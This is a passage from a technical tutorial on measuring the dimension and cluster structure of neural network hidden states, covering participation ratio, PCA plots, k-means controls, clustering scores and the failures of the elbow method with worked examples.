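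D ≈ n / Σ log(r₂/r₁)

with the sum over all n points. An average log ratio of 0.5 therefore gives a dimension of 2.

These estimates depend on the method and are sensitive to noise. Chun and colleagues tested TwoNN on synthetic data with a known local dimension and found that noise made its estimates far too high. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) passed 3,769 chest X-rays through several networks with 1,024 units in the last hidden layer and applied three other neighbour-based methods. Estimates for the same network differed between methods, though all were far below 1,024. When the classes form tight clusters, a point's nearest neighbours belong to its own class, so these methods measure the scatter inside a cluster, not how the clusters are arranged.

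Small samples bias the participation ratio downwards. Under simplifying assumptions, Chun and colleagues derived the approximation

1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true value

where P is the number of inputs and Q the number of units recorded from a much larger population. The 1/Q term matters in brain recordings, but in a trained network the analyst can record every unit and leave it out. If the true value is 50, 100 inputs then give an estimate of about 33, and 1,000 inputs give about 48. Chun and colleagues correct the bias by averaging only over products of activations from distinct inputs. In their Llama 3 test, a tenth of the 483 sentences gave uncorrected estimates that were much too low, although the rise towards the middle layers and the fall afterwards were still visible.

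### Ten classes in 128 dimensions

Suppose a layer of 128 units separates ten equally common classes. The class means have variance 1 in each of nine directions, and noise within the classes adds variance 0.01 in all 128 directions. Independent variances add, so there are nine eigenvalues of 1.01 and 119 of 0.01. The total variance is

9 × 1.01 + 119 × 0.01 = 9.09 + 1.19 = 10.28

The nine class directions hold 9.09/10.28, or 88.4 per cent, of it. The participation ratio is

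10.28² / (9 × 1.01² + 119 × 0.01²) = 105.68/9.19 ≈ 11.5

The 95 per cent rule requires the components to explain a variance of 0.95 × 10.28 = 9.766. The class directions supply 9.09, and the remaining 0.676 requires another 68 components at 0.01 each, for a total of 77. The count is very sensitive to the threshold, since 88 per cent requires nine components and 90 per cent requires 26.

With a noise variance of 0.1, the eigenvalues become 1.1 and 0.1, and the total rises to 21.8. The participation ratio is now 21.8²/12.08 ≈ 39.

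| Measure | Noise variance 0.01 | Noise variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the nine class directions | 88.4% | 45.4% |
| Components for 95% of the variance | 77 | 118 |
| Participation ratio | 11.5 | 39.3 |
| Effective rank | 17.4 | 73.4 |
| Numerical rank, τ = 0.001 | 128 | 128 |

The extra noise hardly affects the classification. The ten class means have equal variance in nine directions, so they form a regular simplex, with each pair √20 ≈ 4.47 apart. The midpoint between two means is 22 standard deviations of the noise from each in the first case and 7 in the second. Both cases have ten well-separated groups, and a nearest-mean classifier would make practically no errors in either. The measures rise because 119 small variances add up.

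In this example, if the mean state has length 10 and lies at right angles to the class directions, skipping the centring step adds 100 to one eigenvalue. With the lower noise, this reduces the participation ratio from 11.5 to 1.2.

The participation ratio also depends on whether the states come from all classes or from one. The noise within a single class is equal in every direction, so the ratio there is 128 at both noise levels. Chou and colleagues compute the ratio for each class and average the results, while many other studies pool the classes. The per-class average and the pooled ratio measure different things and should not be compared.

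### Comparison with shuffled data

None of these measures shows whether a component reflects more than chance. To test this, the analyst can use a version of parallel analysis, shuffling each unit's activations across the inputs independently of the other units. This keeps every unit's variance but destroys the correlations between units. The analyst computes the spectrum of the shuffled data, repeats the shuffle perhaps a hundred times, and keeps the leading components whose eigenvalues exceed, say, the 95th percentile of the shuffled eigenvalues at the same rank.

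If the class signal in the ten-class example spreads evenly over the 128 units, each unit has variance 10.28/128 ≈ 0.08. With 10,000 inputs, the shuffled eigenvalues lie close to this value, and the largest is about 0.10. In the unshuffled data, nine eigenvalues are 1.01, far above 0.10, and the other 119 are below it, so the method keeps nine components. At the higher noise level, the largest shuffled eigenvalue is about 0.21, and the method again keeps nine.

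*Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings* compared several methods of estimating dimension for use on brain recordings. A cut-off on cumulative variance was the least accurate, and parallel analysis was the most accurate linear method.

Shuffling can miss real directions too. If each of the nine class directions coincided with a single unit, the units would already be uncorrelated, so shuffling would leave the spectrum almost unchanged and the method would find no components. It can also miss a direction whose variance is below the shuffled level.

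### Small variance, large effect

PCA orders directions by variance, but the classifier's output also depends on its weights. A principal direction u with eigenvalue λ contributes a term with standard deviation |(w_j − w_k)·u|√λ to the difference between the scores of classes j and k. A direction with variance 1 and a weight difference of 2 therefore affects the scores as much as one with variance 0.01 and a weight difference of 20. The first direction has 99 per cent of their combined variance, so a rule that keeps enough directions to reach 95 per cent would discard the second.

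Trained networks can have this kind of imbalance. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that computes two yes-or-no features of its input, one easy and one hard. The easy feature explains over 50 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one only about 5 per cent, although the output task is the same for both. Most units respond to the easy feature. The original study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), warns that this imbalance may cause PCA simplifications of a network to fail on unusual inputs.

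A direct test is to remove components and measure the accuracy. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for the 512-unit last hidden layer of a ResNet18 that classified the ten categories of CIFAR-10 with 86.84 per cent accuracy. Keeping 48 components, which held 99 per cent of the variance, lowered accuracy by 0.03 percentage points. Keeping nine, which held 90 per cent, lowered it by 0.05 points, but keeping eight lowered it by 3.02 and keeping seven by 5.18. The large drop begins when fewer than K − 1 components remain, as expected if the ten class means span nine directions. The small components had almost no effect on this network's decisions, unlike the hard feature in *Representation biases*. Variance is therefore sometimes a good guide to importance, but only the removal test can confirm it.

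Low-variance directions can also carry information that the class decision ignores. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on eight narrow image collections, such as tissue slides and satellite photographs. In 38 of 40 data splits, images from other sources had more activation outside the leading directions than familiar images did. Discarding the low-variance directions therefore removes a signal that could help detect unfamiliar inputs.

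### Does a higher dimension mean better performance?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether classifiers with higher-dimensional representations are more accurate. Yadav computed the participation ratio of the final representation in 52 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.50, or 0.67 after controlling for the number of parameters. Among eight language models fine-tuned to tell positive from negative film reviews, the correlation was −0.96. The most accurate, ELECTRA-base, had a participation ratio of 1.27 and an accuracy of 95.3 per cent, while BERT-tiny had 4.43 and 83.5 per cent. One likely reason for the reversal is that the means of ImageNet's 1,000 classes can span 999 directions, while the means of the two review classes can span only one. Most of the extra dimension in the film-review models is therefore probably variation within each class.

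Yadav also concludes from experiments with added noise that dimension causally affects accuracy. Noise raised the participation ratio of the ResNet18 from 9.8 to 228.8 and lowered its accuracy by only 1.5 points. In a DenseNet121, the ratio rose by 666 and accuracy fell by 75.7 points. Noise both damages the states directly and raises their dimension, so these experiments cannot separate the two effects. The ResNet18 result resembles the ten-class example, in which the dimension rises steeply while the classes stay apart.

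The match between dimension and number of classes also depends on the data. In six of the eight collections that Yang and colleagues studied, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes. It was 65.3 for 67 kinds of food, in a layer of 2,048 units. But it was 307.9 for only five kinds of rock, because 89.5 per cent of the variance lay within the classes.

A classifier can keep most of its accuracy after a large cut in dimension. In *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution*, Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov (2025) projected the final states of fine-tuned networks into fewer dimensions and retrained only a linear classifier. For a ResNet-50 on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, going from 2,048 dimensions to 128 lowered accuracy from 82.40 to 81.21 per cent with PCA and to 80.19 per cent with a random projection. A vision transformer on a hundred ImageNet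 classes reached 93.98 per cent accuracy with 64 principal components and 94.02 per cent with all 768 dimensions. A full simplex would have 99 directions, more than the 64 used here. The experiments used one random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

A low dimension can be a disadvantage when the states are used for a new task. *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (2026) examined DINOv2-L, an image encoder with 1,024-dimensional states. On one large image collection, fine-tuning reduced the number of components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance from 811 to 293. The ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the states fell from 84.5 to 63.9 per cent. Fine-tuning changed more than the dimension, so the drop in accuracy may have other causes.

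Chou and colleagues tested the link in more networks, using 20 architectures that each had an older and a newer set of ImageNet weights. They measured how well the states of each version supported linear classifiers on nine other image datasets. The newer weights always had higher ImageNet accuracy. To predict which version would transfer better, they used two related measures. The first was a measure of dimension within the classes that gives more weight to points important for separating them. The second was how useful the compression of each class is for separating it from the others. The version with higher values on both did better in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 per cent. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right only 37 per cent of the time. For one RegNet, the older weights had a dimension of 10.5 and an accuracy of 41.8 per cent on aircraft types, while the newer weights had a dimension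 of 8.8 and an accuracy of 28.0 per cent.

The pattern has exceptions. For the largest vision transformer, the older weights had the higher dimension but did better on only one of the nine datasets. When the classes stayed the same and the images were corrupted, for example by noise or fog, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

*Optimal Representation Size* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why results differ. In its simplified model, the best dimension depends on the amount of data for pretraining and for the new task, the noise in the task, the structure of the inputs, and how closely the useful signals align with the high-variance directions.

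### What a two-dimensional plot can hide

Many studies plot hidden states along the first two principal components. In the ten-class example with low noise, these two components account for 2.02/10.28 of the variance, less than 20 per cent. All nine class directions have equal variance, so the plane PCA returns within them depends on small random variations in the sample.

One possible plane puts the mean of class 1 at (3, 0), class 2 at (−0.33, 2.98), and the other eight classes together at (−0.33, −0.37). This plot shows three clusters, although all ten class means are equally far apart in the full space. Another plane, with the same variance, puts the ten means evenly around a circle of radius 1.41, with neighbours 0.87 apart. At the low noise level, this second plot shows ten clusters. At the high noise level, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 in each direction, so neighbouring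 clusters overlap and the plot looks like a ring.

A clear gap in a PCA plot corresponds to a gap in the full space, because a projection can only shorten distances. A single blob is much weaker evidence that the points form one group, since groups inside it may be far apart in directions the plot leaves out.

Outliers can also hide groups. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* found that in the intermediate layers of GPT-2 and LLaMa, the state vectors at the first position of a text are far longer than the others, so its later plots often omit them. If one state in a thousand lay 100 units from the mean in the ten-class example, it would add about 10 to the variance in one direction. That is almost as much as the total variance of all the other states, so the first component would mostly show the outlier.

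The same study plots all 15 pairs of the first six components rather than only the first pair. It also projects another set of states onto components fitted to the first set, which keeps the axes fixed when comparing conditions. Nine class directions would give 36 pairs, and even these plots could miss a separation that is clear only when several directions are combined. Measuring distances between class means in the full space avoids this problem when the labels are known, and clustering in the full space can be used to look for groups without labels.

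## Clustering the states and comparing the clusters with the classes

A plot can hide groups, so analysts usually look for them by running k-means on the high-dimensional hidden states. The clusters they find depend on how they scale the states, initialize the algorithm and choose k. They also need to compare these clusters with the class labels, and with clusters found in data that should contain no learned groups.

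### Running k-means on activations

K-means uses squared distances, so the units and directions with the highest variance influence the clusters most. As with PCA, the original scale of the layer is a sensible default, and two common rescalings can make the clustering worse. Whitening divides each principal component by its standard deviation. In the earlier example of ten classes in 128 dimensions, with noise variance 0.01, this raises the noise from 12 to 93 per cent of the total variance. Rescaling every state to length one discards differences in length, which the toy classifier relies on. After this rescaling, the class B state (5, 4) is closer to the class C state (9, 8) than to the other member of its own class.

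The next choice is the number of random starts. In the ten-class example, ten centres drawn uniformly from the data land in ten different classes with probability 10!/10¹⁰, or 0.04 per cent. Reassignment corrects some of the starts that miss a class, but it can also stop with one class split and two merged, as it did on the toy classifier. Starting centres from k-means++ cover all ten classes about one time in six, so twenty such starts have about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one that covers them all.

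Failed runs are easy to recognise here by their high SSE. The correct clusters give an SSE of 1.28 per state, which is the noise variance summed over 128 directions. Merging two classes adds 1.0, because a fifth of the states then belong to a class whose mean is at squared distance 5 from the shared centre. Splitting another class removes almost none of this increase.

The centres should come from one set of inputs and the scores from another. The analyst computes the mean, any PCA directions and the centres on the first set, then assigns each state in the second set to its nearest centre without moving the centres. Using separate sets matters most for small clusters. The mean of m states lies closer to those states than to new ones from the same group. Its average squared distance is 1 − 1/m times the group's variance for the states used to compute it and 1 + 1/m times the variance for new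 ones. With five states per cluster, the SSE per state is therefore 50 per cent higher on new inputs, even when the clusters are real.

### Reducing the states with PCA first

Running PCA before k-means saves time and removes noise. Lin and Fukuyama (2025) warn in *DRtool* that noise in high-dimensional data makes distances unreliable and clusters hard to distinguish. In the ten-class example, keeping nine components lowers the SSE of the correct clusters from 1.28 to 0.09 per state, while merging two classes still adds 1.0. The wrong solution then has 12 times the SSE of the correct one, compared with 1.8 times in the full space.

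PCA and k-means also have a mathematical link, which is easiest to see with two clusters. Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the centred hidden states, and let the clusters contain n₁ and n₂ states. Define a vector q with the entry √(n₂/(n·n₁)) for every state in the first cluster and −√(n₁/(n·n₂)) for every state in the second. Its entries sum to zero and their squares sum to one, and

SSE = ‖X‖² − ‖Xᵀq‖²

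The best clustering is therefore the two-valued q that maximizes ‖Xᵀq‖². The restriction to two values makes the problem hard. If q can be any unit vector, the solution is the list of the states' positions along the first principal component, rescaled to length one, and the maximum of ‖Xᵀq‖² is nλ₁.

Ding and He (2004), in *K-means Clustering via Principal Component Analysis*, proved that principal components solve this relaxed form of the k-means problem. For k clusters, the first k − 1 components are enough. Dropping a restriction can only lower the minimum, so the eigenvalues give a lower bound:

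SSE/n ≥ total variance − (λ₁ + … + λ_{k−1})

In the ten-class example the bound is 10.28 − 9.09 = 1.19, close to the actual SSE of 1.28. The bound can also be very loose. With k = 2 on the toy classifier, it is 3, but the best two clusters have a total SSE of 35. Along the first component, class A is at −5.66, class B at 0 and class C at 5.66, so the relaxed solution doesn't determine which side class B belongs on.

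The link also doesn't guarantee that the leading components separate the groups. Suppose two classes sit at +1 and −1 on one axis, and both spread with variance 9 along a second axis. The second axis is then the first principal component, with 90 per cent of the variance, and an analyst who keeps only that component loses the difference between the classes.

The lower bound limits how much the reduction can increase the SSE. Suppose the analyst keeps k − 1 components and finds the best clusters there. The SSE of these clusters in the full space is their SSE along the kept directions plus, at most, all the variance in the discarded ones. The SSE along the kept directions cannot exceed the best full-space SSE, because dropping directions never lengthens distances. The lower bound shows that the discarded variance cannot exceed it either, so the total is at most twice the best possible SSE.

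Cohen, Elder and colleagues (2014), in *Dimensionality Reduction for k-Means Clustering and Low Rank Approximation*, lowered the factor from 2 to 1 + ε by keeping k/ε directions, rounded up. For ten clusters and an SSE within 10 per cent of the best, this means keeping 100 directions. That is a small reduction for a layer of 128 units but a large one for a layer of 2,048, and fewer directions are enough when the spectrum is uneven. They also constructed data in which the leading directions preserve a Gaussian cloud and collapse the real clusters. The guarantee applies to the SSE and not to which states are grouped together, so the clustering is worth repeating in the full space to compare the two results.

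Clustering a t-SNE or UMAP plot is riskier. Both methods distort high-dimensional data to fit it into two dimensions, and Lin and Fukuyama note that the plots often show clusters where the data have none.

### Three scores from one table

To compare clusters with classes, the analyst counts how many members of each class fall in each cluster. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* works through an example with 17 points, which lecture slides from UCLA set out as a table:

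| Cluster | Crosses | Circles | Diamonds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Cluster 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Cluster 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 4 | 17 |

Purity is the fraction of points that belong to the most common class in their cluster. Here, purity is (5 + 4 + 3)/17 ≈ 0.71.

The Rand index looks at pairs of points instead. Of the 136 possible pairs, 40 share a cluster, 44 share a class and 20 share both. Another 72 share neither, so the clusters and classes agree on 92 pairs, and the Rand index is 92/136 ≈ 0.68. Much of this agreement would occur by chance. The adjusted Rand index subtracts the number of shared pairs to expect from random clusters of the same sizes, 40 × 44/136 ≈ 12.9, and divides by the largest possible excess:

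(20 − 12.9) / ((40 + 44)/2 − 12.9) ≈ 0.24

A perfect match scores 1, random clusters score 0 on average, and negative values are possible.

Normalised mutual information measures how much the cluster reveals about the class. If p_ab is the fraction of points in cluster a and class b, and p_a and p_b are the fractions in each separately, the mutual information is

I = Σ p_ab log(p_ab / (p_a p_b))

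With natural logarithms, the mutual information I for the table is 0.392. The entropy −Σ p log p is 1.095 for the clusters and 1.055 for the classes. Dividing I by the average of the two entropies gives 0.36, as does dividing it by the square root of their product, which some definitions use instead.

The labels can be the true classes or the network's own predictions. Predictions are often better for studying what the network does, because a misclassified image may lie in the cluster of its predicted class. For a recurrent network, the labels can also be the states of an automaton.

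### Why purity rises with k

Splitting a cluster can never lower purity. Each part can keep the old majority class as its label, which leaves the number of matches unchanged, and a part with a different majority adds to it. The scores for several clusterings of the same 17 points show the effect:

| Clustering | Purity | Adjusted Rand index | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All points in one cluster | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
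| The three clusters above | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| The same, with the circle in cluster 1 on its own | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Every point on its own | 1 | 0 | 0.54 |

Purity is highest for the useless clustering in the last row, which puts each of the 17 points in its own cluster. Stanford NLP recommends normalised mutual information for comparing different numbers of clusters, because the entropy in its denominator grows with k. That penalty is too weak here, since the single-point clusters still score higher than the three clusters. The adjusted Rand index returns to zero for the single-point clusters, so it is the safest of these scores for comparing different values of k.

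A single score does not show whether the clusters are too fine or too coarse. If each of ten equal classes splits evenly into two clusters, the adjusted Rand index is about 0.64 when there are many states. If the classes merge in pairs instead, it is about 0.62. The effective state count could be 20 in the first case and five in the second, so the full table should accompany the scores.

### Setting k to the number of classes

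An analyst who sets k = 10 because the task has ten classes cannot then report ten states as a finding about the network, because the analyst chose that number. A high adjusted Rand index at k = 10 shows that the states separate by class, but not that there are ten groups.

Suppose each class in the ten-class example consists of two equal subgroups one unit apart, in a direction perpendicular to the differences between classes. At the lower noise level, the subgroups are ten standard deviations apart, so the network has 20 distinct clusters. The class means are 4.47 apart, so k-means with k = 10 still recovers the classes, and purity, adjusted Rand index and normalised mutual information are all 1. Setting k to the number of classes would also undercount the clusters in the parity network that counts ones modulo 4, whose states form four groups although the task has two answers.

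To avoid the circularity, the analyst has to choose k without using the labels, from a range that includes values below and above the number of classes, and only then compare the clusters with the labels. Results at k = 10 are still useful for the narrower question of whether ten clusters match the ten classes.

### Four controls

High agreement between the clusters and the labels can have several explanations besides learning, and each needs its own control. The analyst should keep the inputs, k and the number of starts the same throughout.

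To test whether the clusters match the classes better than chance, the analyst keeps the clusters fixed, randomly permutes the labels many times, and recomputes the score each time. Comparing the original score with the shuffled scores corrects for small clusters and unequal classes, both of which raise purity. For example, if the clusters are pairs of states from ten equal classes, shuffled labels give an average purity of about 0.55. This control does not test whether the states form separate groups, because the clusters are the same before and after the shuffle.

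Running k-means on the raw inputs tests whether the groups were already in the data. Many images of the digit 1 have similar pixels, so k-means can partly sort handwritten digits without any network. If the pixel clusters match the classes as well as the hidden-state clusters do, the hidden-state clusters are not evidence that the network created the grouping.

Comparing the trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture tests whether the layers produce the clusters without training. Random weights can preserve much of the similarity between inputs, and operations such as pooling can add to it. The comparison should use several random initialisations. If the trained network scores well above the untrained ones, the difference is due to training.

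To test whether k-means has only cut up a continuous spread of states, the analyst draws as many points as there are hidden states from a single Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance, and clusters them in the same way. This Gaussian cloud has the same principal components, eigenvalues and participation ratio as the states, but only one group. In the ten-class example at the lower noise level, dividing the cloud evenly into ten leaves an SSE of about 7.6 per state, compared with 1.28 for the real classes. At the higher noise level, the values are about 18.9 and 12.8. The states are therefore much more concentrated than their covariance alone requires.

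A better result than the Gaussian reference shows only that the states are not Gaussian, since a ring or a curved sheet could also produce one. Lin and Fukuyama developed a test against a wider set of single-peaked distributions. It connects all the points with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length, and counts the paths that cross between two chosen groups. Few crossings suggest a gap between the groups. For comparison, the test simulates a single cluster whose density near the boundary is as low as a single peak allows, under simplifying assumptions. This makes the test less likely to mistake one cluster for two.

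In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) used the shuffled-label control on networks trained on MNIST. They clustered the networks' downstream maps, not their activations. For one input and one layer, the downstream map is the matrix that converts a small change in the layer's values before the nonlinearity into a change in the outputs, with the later weights and slopes held fixed. Their clusters therefore group inputs for which the rest of the network passes on changes in similar ways, and two inputs in the same cluster could have different hidden states.

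The states were clustered in two ways, with k-means set to ten groups and with a rule that limits the diameter of each group and lets the number of groups vary. In the third hidden layer of one network with ReLU units, the second method found 11 groups after 500 passes through the data, with a purity of 0.999. Shuffling the labels while keeping the group sizes fixed gave a purity of about 0.11, so chance cannot explain the match between groups and classes. This control alone does not rule out similarity between the raw images as an explanation.

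A network with GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, had 114 groups with a purity of 0.998 when it first reached high accuracy. By pass 250, the number of groups had fallen to ten, while purity had barely changed, rising to 1.000. Lanzillotta and Hofmann also tracked the adjusted Rand index and the share of inputs that were alone in a group, because isolated points can raise purity without any organisation by class.

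### Shapes that k-means misreads

K-means works best on round groups of similar size and spread. Other shapes can produce tidy but misleading clusters:

| Shape | What k-means does | Visible symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Elongated groups | Cuts across the long axis | Centres differ mainly along the first component, and each cluster has the same mix of classes |
| Groups of unequal size | Splits a large group and merges small ones | One class fills two clusters, while another cluster contains two classes |
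| One group around another | Cuts through both | Each cluster contains part of the core and part of the surrounding group |
| Groups within groups | Finds the level that k happens to match | Several values of k give clean, stable clusters |
| Continuous spread | Cuts it into pieces | Boundaries move between starts, and many states lie almost halfway between two centres |

The two elongated classes at +1 and −1, with variance 9 along the other axis, show why more starts do not help. Separating the classes correctly leaves an SSE of 9 per state. If the spread is Gaussian, cutting both classes across the middle removes 2/π, or 64 per cent, of the variance along the long axis. This leaves 3.27 along that axis and 1 between the classes, for a total of 4.27. The wrong clusters have less than half the SSE of the correct ones, so a better search is more likely to find the wrong clusters.

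Unequal class sizes cause a similar problem. Suppose one class has 900 states with variance 1 in each direction, and two tight classes have 50 states each and lie 4 apart. With k = 3, splitting the large class lowers the SSE by about 900 × 0.637 ≈ 573. Merging the small classes adds only 100 × 2² = 400, so the solution with the lowest SSE splits the large class and merges the small ones.

When one group surrounds another, two k-means clusters cannot separate them, because the border between two clusters is always flat and lies halfway between their centres.

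A continuous ring of states with no core has no natural cluster boundaries. If the states are evenly spread around the ring, rotating the clusters does not change the SSE. Two runs with k = 4 can therefore place their boundaries 45 degrees apart, which gives an adjusted Rand index of only 0.33 between them.

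## The elbow method and where it fails

The most common rule for choosing k without labels is the elbow method. The analyst runs k-means for a range of k, plots the SSE against k, and picks the value after which the curve seems to flatten. The first clusters should lower the SSE a lot because they separate real groups, while later ones lower it only a little because they split groups that are already compact. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) still teaches the method as a way to get a candidate value, but warns that the choice is subjective when the curve has no clear bend. For hidden states, this reasoning is exactly right in one idealised arrangement, but in other arrangements the elbow is in the wrong place even when every class has shrunk to a point.

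### Thorndike's suggestion and doubts

The elbow method dates from September 1953, when the psychologist Robert Thorndike gave his presidential address to the Psychometric Society. In *Who Belongs in the Family?*, Thorndike (1953) wanted to sort 12 Air Force jobs, from cook to radio mechanic, into families. Supervisors had rated each job on 19 attributes, such as strength and accuracy. For each number of families, he looked for the grouping with the smallest average distance between jobs in the same family, then plotted that distance (not the SSE) against the number of families.

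He said that, intuitively, "a sudden marked flattening of the curve" should identify the right number. He then tested this on three synthetic data sets, each made by scattering points around four known locations, and found little support for the idea in the curves. He would have preferred a significance test for each drop but could not produce one, and he suspected that such a test would have to assume normal distributions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of separate clusters. He admitted to being "stumped" about when to stop adding families. Finally, he suggested fixing the number by "administrative fiat", for instance because an organisation can manage only six different appraisals of each person.

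### The curve falls without any clusters

The SSE falls as k grows, whatever the data look like. Adding a centre at a data point that does not already have one removes that point's error without increasing any other's. The SSE reaches zero when k equals the number of distinct points.

For data spread evenly over a region, the rate of the fall depends on the dimension. Points spread along an interval of length b have variance b²/12. If k-means cuts the interval into k equal pieces, the variance around each centre is b²/(12k²), so the SSE falls as 1/k². In d dimensions, cutting every side of a cube into m parts gives k = m^d smaller cubes. Squared distances shrink by a factor of m², which is k^(2/d), and therefore

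SSE(k) ≈ SSE(1) · k^(−2/d)

Pérez-Reche (2026), in *The elbow statistic*, takes the same power of k from quantisation theory, where it holds for large k. In two dimensions, this makes the SSE proportional to 1/k, so it falls from 100 per cent at k = 1 to 50, 33, 25 and 20 per cent at k = 2 to 5. The curve drops steeply at first and then flattens, which is enough to suggest an elbow around k = 3 or 4.

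Schubert (2022) uses 1/k as a simple baseline for data without clusters in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*. He derives it for one dimension by summing the variances of the k slices. But each slice holds only 1/k of the points, so the variances should be averaged, and the one-dimensional curve falls as 1/k². The 1/k baseline is correct for two dimensions.

The power law describes the curve poorly at small k when the dimension is high. Halving every side of a 128-dimensional cube produces 2¹²⁸ cells, far more than any analyst would use. Two clusters can halve only one side, which removes three quarters of the variance along that side but only 0.6 per cent of the total variance.

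### Where the elbow is exact

Suppose that K classes have n states each, that every class has shrunk to a point, and that every pair of class means is at the same squared distance D. This is the arrangement that full neural collapse produces. The SSE of one cluster equals the sum of squared distances over all pairs of its points, divided by the number of points. If a cluster contains m whole classes, it has mn points and m(m − 1)/2 pairs of classes, and each pair of classes supplies n² pairs of points at squared distance D. Its SSE is therefore

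[m(m − 1)/2] · n²D / (mn) = nD(m − 1)/2

Summing over the k clusters turns the m − 1 terms into K − k, because the clusters contain K classes between them:

SSE(k) = nD(K − k)/2

The SSE does not depend on which classes share a cluster. It falls in a straight line to zero at k = K and stays there. Without the noise, the earlier ten-class example has D = 20, so the SSE starts at 90n and falls by 10n with every added cluster until k = 10. The analyst has to test values above ten to see the corner, since a plot that stops at ten shows only a straight line.

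A straight descent is not enough to show that the data contain classes. Pérez-Reche shows that for N points from one round cloud, with variance σ² in each direction, the SSE approaches dσ²(N − k) as the dimension d grows. This matches the formula for equidistant classes because in very high dimensions all the points are about equally far apart, at squared distance 2dσ², so they behave like N classes of one point each. Setting n = 1, K = N and D = 2dσ² in that formula gives the same line. Only a corner well before k = N distinguishes real classes from such a cloud.

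The result also depends on the classes being equal in size. In an example with ten collapsed, equidistant classes and D = 2, five classes have 900 states each and five have 100 each. The best SSE is 4,180 at k = 1, 786 at k = 5 and 400 at k = 6, where each large class has its own cluster and the small classes share the sixth. The SSE then falls by only 100 per added cluster, reaching zero at k = 10. Most people would put the elbow at five or six rather than ten.

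### Ten collapsed classes with an elbow at two

Unequal distances between classes can cause larger errors. Suppose ten equally common classes have each shrunk to a point, and the points form two groups of five. The squared distance is 1 between classes in the same group and 9 between classes in different groups. A network might come close to this if its classes were five animals and five vehicles.

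At k = 1 there are 20 pairs of classes within the groups and 25 pairs across them, so

SSE(1) = n(20 × 1 + 25 × 9)/10 = 24.5n

With two clusters, each holds one group of five equidistant classes and has an SSE of n(5 − 1)/2 = 2n, for a total of 4n. From there, the straight-line formula applies inside each group, and every extra cluster removes 0.5n:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
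| SSE/n | 24.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a second cluster removes 84 per cent of the initial SSE, and each of the next eight removes 2 per cent. The visible elbow is at two, although there are ten perfectly tight groups and the output layer separates all of them. The curve also bends at ten, but that bend is only a fiftieth of the plot's full height.

The corner at ten is still easy to see when the distances between classes are less unequal. In the low-dimensional arrangement that Súkeník and colleagues constructed, each class has the same value in a different pair of five coordinates and zero in the rest. If that value is 1, the squared distances are 2 and 4. The SSE is 12n with one cluster, 9n with two, 7n with three and 6n with four, and then falls by n per cluster until it reaches zero at ten. A departure from a simplex therefore doesn't hide the corner unless the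 two scales of distance are far apart.

### Noise in low and high dimensions

Real classes have some scatter, so the curve keeps falling after k = K, because k-means can always cut a class in half. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, give the share of a Gaussian class's SSE that the best split removes:

(2/π) · λ₁/(λ₁ + … + λ_d)

where the λ's are the eigenvalues of the class's covariance matrix, largest first. In a round class they are all equal, and the share is 2/(πd). That is 32 per cent in two dimensions and 0.5 per cent in 128.

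A single round cloud in two dimensions can therefore produce a convincing elbow. Splitting it optimally into two, three and four clusters leaves 68, 46 and 36 per cent of its one-cluster SSE. The successive drops are 32, 22 and 10 points, so an analyst looking for a bend would find one at three or four clusters. In 128 dimensions, the same kind of cloud gives a nearly flat line. Projecting hidden states onto two principal components before running k-means therefore produces a false elbow that would not have appeared in the full space.

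The advantage of the full space is clear in the ten-class simplex with noise variance 0.01. Each added cluster up to the tenth lowers the SSE by 1.0 per state. The eleventh splits one class, which contains a tenth of the states, and lowers the SSE by only 0.0006 per state.

High dimension can still hide the corner by raising the whole curve. If the noise variance is 0.5 in all 128 directions, the midpoint between two class means is 3.2 standard deviations from each, so the classes hardly overlap. But the SSE per state falls only from 73 at k = 1 to about 64 at k = 10. On an axis that starts at zero, that drop takes up the top 12 per cent of the plot, and the curve looks almost level throughout.

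These figures also assume many states. According to the formula, splitting a class of n states in half reduces the SSE by 2nσ²/π, where σ² is the noise variance. Giving a single state its own cluster reduces it by about dσ², which for d = 128 is the larger reduction whenever a class has fewer than about 200 states. With small samples, the curve therefore falls faster beyond K than the formula predicts, because k-means is fitting the noise.

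### When a stretched class splits first

Hidden states within a class are often more spread out in some directions than in others, and then the order in which k-means finds the groups can change. Suppose one class of n states has variance λ along its longest axis, and two other tight classes of n states each are at squared distance D from each other. Splitting the stretched class lowers the SSE by 2nλ/π. Separating the other two lowers it by nD/2. The stretched class splits first if

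λ > πD/4 ≈ 0.79D

or, put another way, if its standard deviation along that axis is more than 0.89 times the distance between the other two means.

For example, let D = 4 and λ = 5, and let the stretched class lie far from the pair. With k = 2, k-means separates the stretched class from the pair. With k = 3, it cuts the stretched class in two, because this removes 3.2n while separating the pair would remove only 2n. The result has the right number of clusters but the wrong groups. The fourth cluster separates the pair, and the fifth removes another 0.9n by cutting the stretched class into three. After the first large drop, the successive drops are 3.2n, 2n and 0.9n, so the curve has no corner at three.

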